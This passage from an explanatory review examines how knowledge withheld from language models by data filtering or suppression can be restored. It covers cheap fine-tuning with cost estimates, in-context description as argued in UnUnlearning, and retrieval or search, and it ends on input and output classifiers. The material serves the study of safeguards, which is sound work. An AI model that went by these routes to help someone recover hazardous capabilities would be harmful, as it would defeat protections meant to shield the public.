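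Restoring withheld medical knowledge took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after filtering, but the cost would still be small. The filtered billion-parameter model needed 100,000 medical tokens, about the length of a novel, and the suppressed one needed 2.09 million. At the protein study's assumed speed and price, training on the larger amount would take about 40 seconds on one processor and cost about 4 cents, up from a fraction of a cent. The same factor would raise the cost of EleutherAI's $50 run to $1,000, though nobody has tried suppression on a model of that size or on hazardous knowledge.

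A model can match the loss on medical papers without recovering its medical knowledge. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still trailed the filtered ones after much longer fine-tuning, equal to 0.08 per cent of pretraining. By then, models with token filtering did just as badly. Combining the two methods might work better than either alone, but Glarou and Jaggi left that for later work. They also tried a variant of suppression that looked far stronger at the end of pretraining but lost nearly all of that extra effect within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

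### Why larger models look both cheaper and dearer to restore

Rathi and Radford found that withheld knowledge was easier to restore in larger filtered models, while the protein study found that it was harder. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies measure restoration relative to different quantities.

If a model has N parameters, learned from D tokens in pretraining and needs R tokens to relearn the subject, then

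computing to relearn ≈ 6 × N × R

share of pretraining = R ÷ D

Model size appears in the first formula but cancels out of the second. Rathi and Radford reported the share, and they gave larger models more pretraining text, roughly in proportion to their size. The share therefore falls as models grow unless R grows at least as fast. The protein researchers gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so the share could fall only if larger models needed less text to recover.

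One experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows both trends. They used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. The shares and operation counts below follow from their figures.

| | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2.3 billion | 20.6 billion | 9 times more |
| **Filtering alone:** tokens to relearn | 130,000 | 100,000 | slightly fewer |
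| Share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | 12 times smaller |
| Computing (trillion operations) | 88 | 620 | 7 times more |
| **With suppression:** tokens to relearn | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 5 times more |
| Share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | 1.7 times smaller |
| Computing (trillion operations) | 260 | 13,000 | 49 times more |

With filtering alone, the compute needed for relearning fell 12-fold as a share of pretraining compute but rose 7-fold in absolute terms, while the amount of medical text needed hardly changed. Even with suppression, the share fell, although the absolute amount of compute needed kept rising.

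One real disagreement remains, over whether larger models need more text. The protein researchers say they do, because their larger models learned more from each step of further training, but not enough to make up for starting further behind. The evidence is weak for the last increase in size, though, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger model uses 4.1 times as many operations per token. On the hidden-letter test, the smaller model needed 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the same amount of text would take the larger one about 17–19 × 10¹⁸. Its measured range was 14–24 × 10¹⁸, so it may have needed no more text than the smaller model. The results for ranking mutations and for the smaller models support the researchers' claim better.

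Studies also differ in what they count as recovery. A filtered protein model had to match an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models perform better, so the target rose with size. Marosi and Antal's chess models had to reach a fixed level, and the more advanced ones needed less text to reach it. A fixed level is also the test for someone who needs a particular ability and doesn't care how well an unfiltered model performs. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small sample, and their larger filtered models regained less from it, as expected if they started further behind.

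Someone trying to undo a filter cares about how much money and how many documents it takes, and the share of pretraining is irrelevant to them. Developers can use that share to judge whether the safeguard is keeping pace with spending on the model, and by that measure filtering alone is falling behind.

The dollar cost could still become an obstacle for very large models, as the protein researchers suggest. On the hidden-letter test, the cost of recovery rose almost with the square of model size between 150 and 650 million parameters, and roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion. At 300 billion parameters, recovery would cost about $8,000 if the slower trend continued, which a determined group could probably afford, or $800,000 if the faster one did. Two comparisons between small models are too few to show which estimate is closer.

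### Why removed knowledge can return in a prompt

Some users can restore missing knowledge without changing a model's weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that a model can regain this knowledge from its input alone, however thoroughly a developer removed it. Their argument relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

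Their illustration uses six features. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that the model cannot reason about tigers. The model must still retain the concepts of cats, size and stripes to reason about cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. Removing the concept of stripes as well would prevent this, but the model could no longer reason about zebras.

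In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the model after removal and x a question about tigers, the claim is that

M′(description + x) ≈ M(x)

The argument applies however the concept went missing, including when training-data filters kept a model from ever reading about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

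The paper argues from examples and reports no experiments, and its example favors the argument. It defines a tiger entirely in terms of things the model already knows, but a temperature that somebody had to find by experiment can't be put together that way, so the user would have to supply the number. The argument also assumes that the user can describe a tiger. A user who already knows the dangerous fact gains little by getting the model to repeat it.

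With search, users don't need to have the description themselves, because the tool can find it for them. EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the right abstract was in the prompt. The protein researchers suspect that models that look up related sequences while they work could get around a filter in the same way, but they did not test any such models.

### What a model adds for someone who can search

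The usual reply, which EleutherAI gave about its open-book test, is that someone who has the right page can read it without the model's help. The best practical evidence for this is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Every novice in the trial had the internet, and those who also had leading models of mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those who had only the internet.

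The reply is weaker when the work draws on many sources. Reading two hundred papers of 8,000 words each would take more than 100 hours at 250 words a minute, and a novice would not understand most of them. A model can process the same papers far faster, identify where two of them disagree about a step, and adapt the result to the user's equipment. The user could not have looked up that answer, because no single page contains it.

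How well a model uses retrieved text depends partly on what it already knew. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text, then gave them five retrieved passages with each question. On most of the nine sets of general questions, the passages raised the probability of the right answer more for small, lightly trained models, but on most of the multiple-choice sets, they improved the choice of answer more for large, well-trained models.

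Both can be true because a passage can also make wrong answers more probable. A page on Mongolian cities might raise a weak model's probability for "Ulaanbaatar" from 1 to 10 per cent and for "Darkhan", another city, from 2 to 15, so the right answer becomes much more probable but remains less probable than the wrong one. A stronger model is more likely to use the page to tell the two apart.

Singh and colleagues also found that passages from a model's own training text gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of passages it had never seen. Much of the value of looking up a text evidently comes from having it in view, even for a model that was trained on it. This narrows an unfiltered model's advantage over a filtered one when both can search.

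A filtered frontier model would be strong in general but ignorant of one subject. Singh and colleagues varied how much their models had learned overall, so their results cannot show whether general skill or knowledge of the subject does more to help a model use what it reads. Search would undo most of a filter's effect if general skill matters more. If subject knowledge matters more, the filtered model would choose poor search terms, trust bad sources and miss what an expert would notice. Rathi and Radford's filtered models showed a hint of this second problem. They could recognise medical text but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling one branch of medicine from another.

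An experiment could separate the two by giving the same tasks to a filtered model with search, an otherwise identical unfiltered model with search, and people who have search but no model. Each task would have to draw on many documents. EleutherAI's test used one abstract per question, and Singh and colleagues used short passages from a fixed collection and didn't let the model search again after reading them. Current models can search repeatedly, so both tests probably understate what search restores.

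On a closed model, a training-data filter may still help in a way that the open-book scores don't measure. If the dangerous knowledge is in the weights, a classifier can catch it only in the answer. A filtered model needs the dangerous text in its input, so the provider can also check for it there and control which pages the search tool returns. Users can disguise the text or spread it over several conversations, but that takes effort and some understanding of the subject. Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware faces no such checks and needs only the documents.
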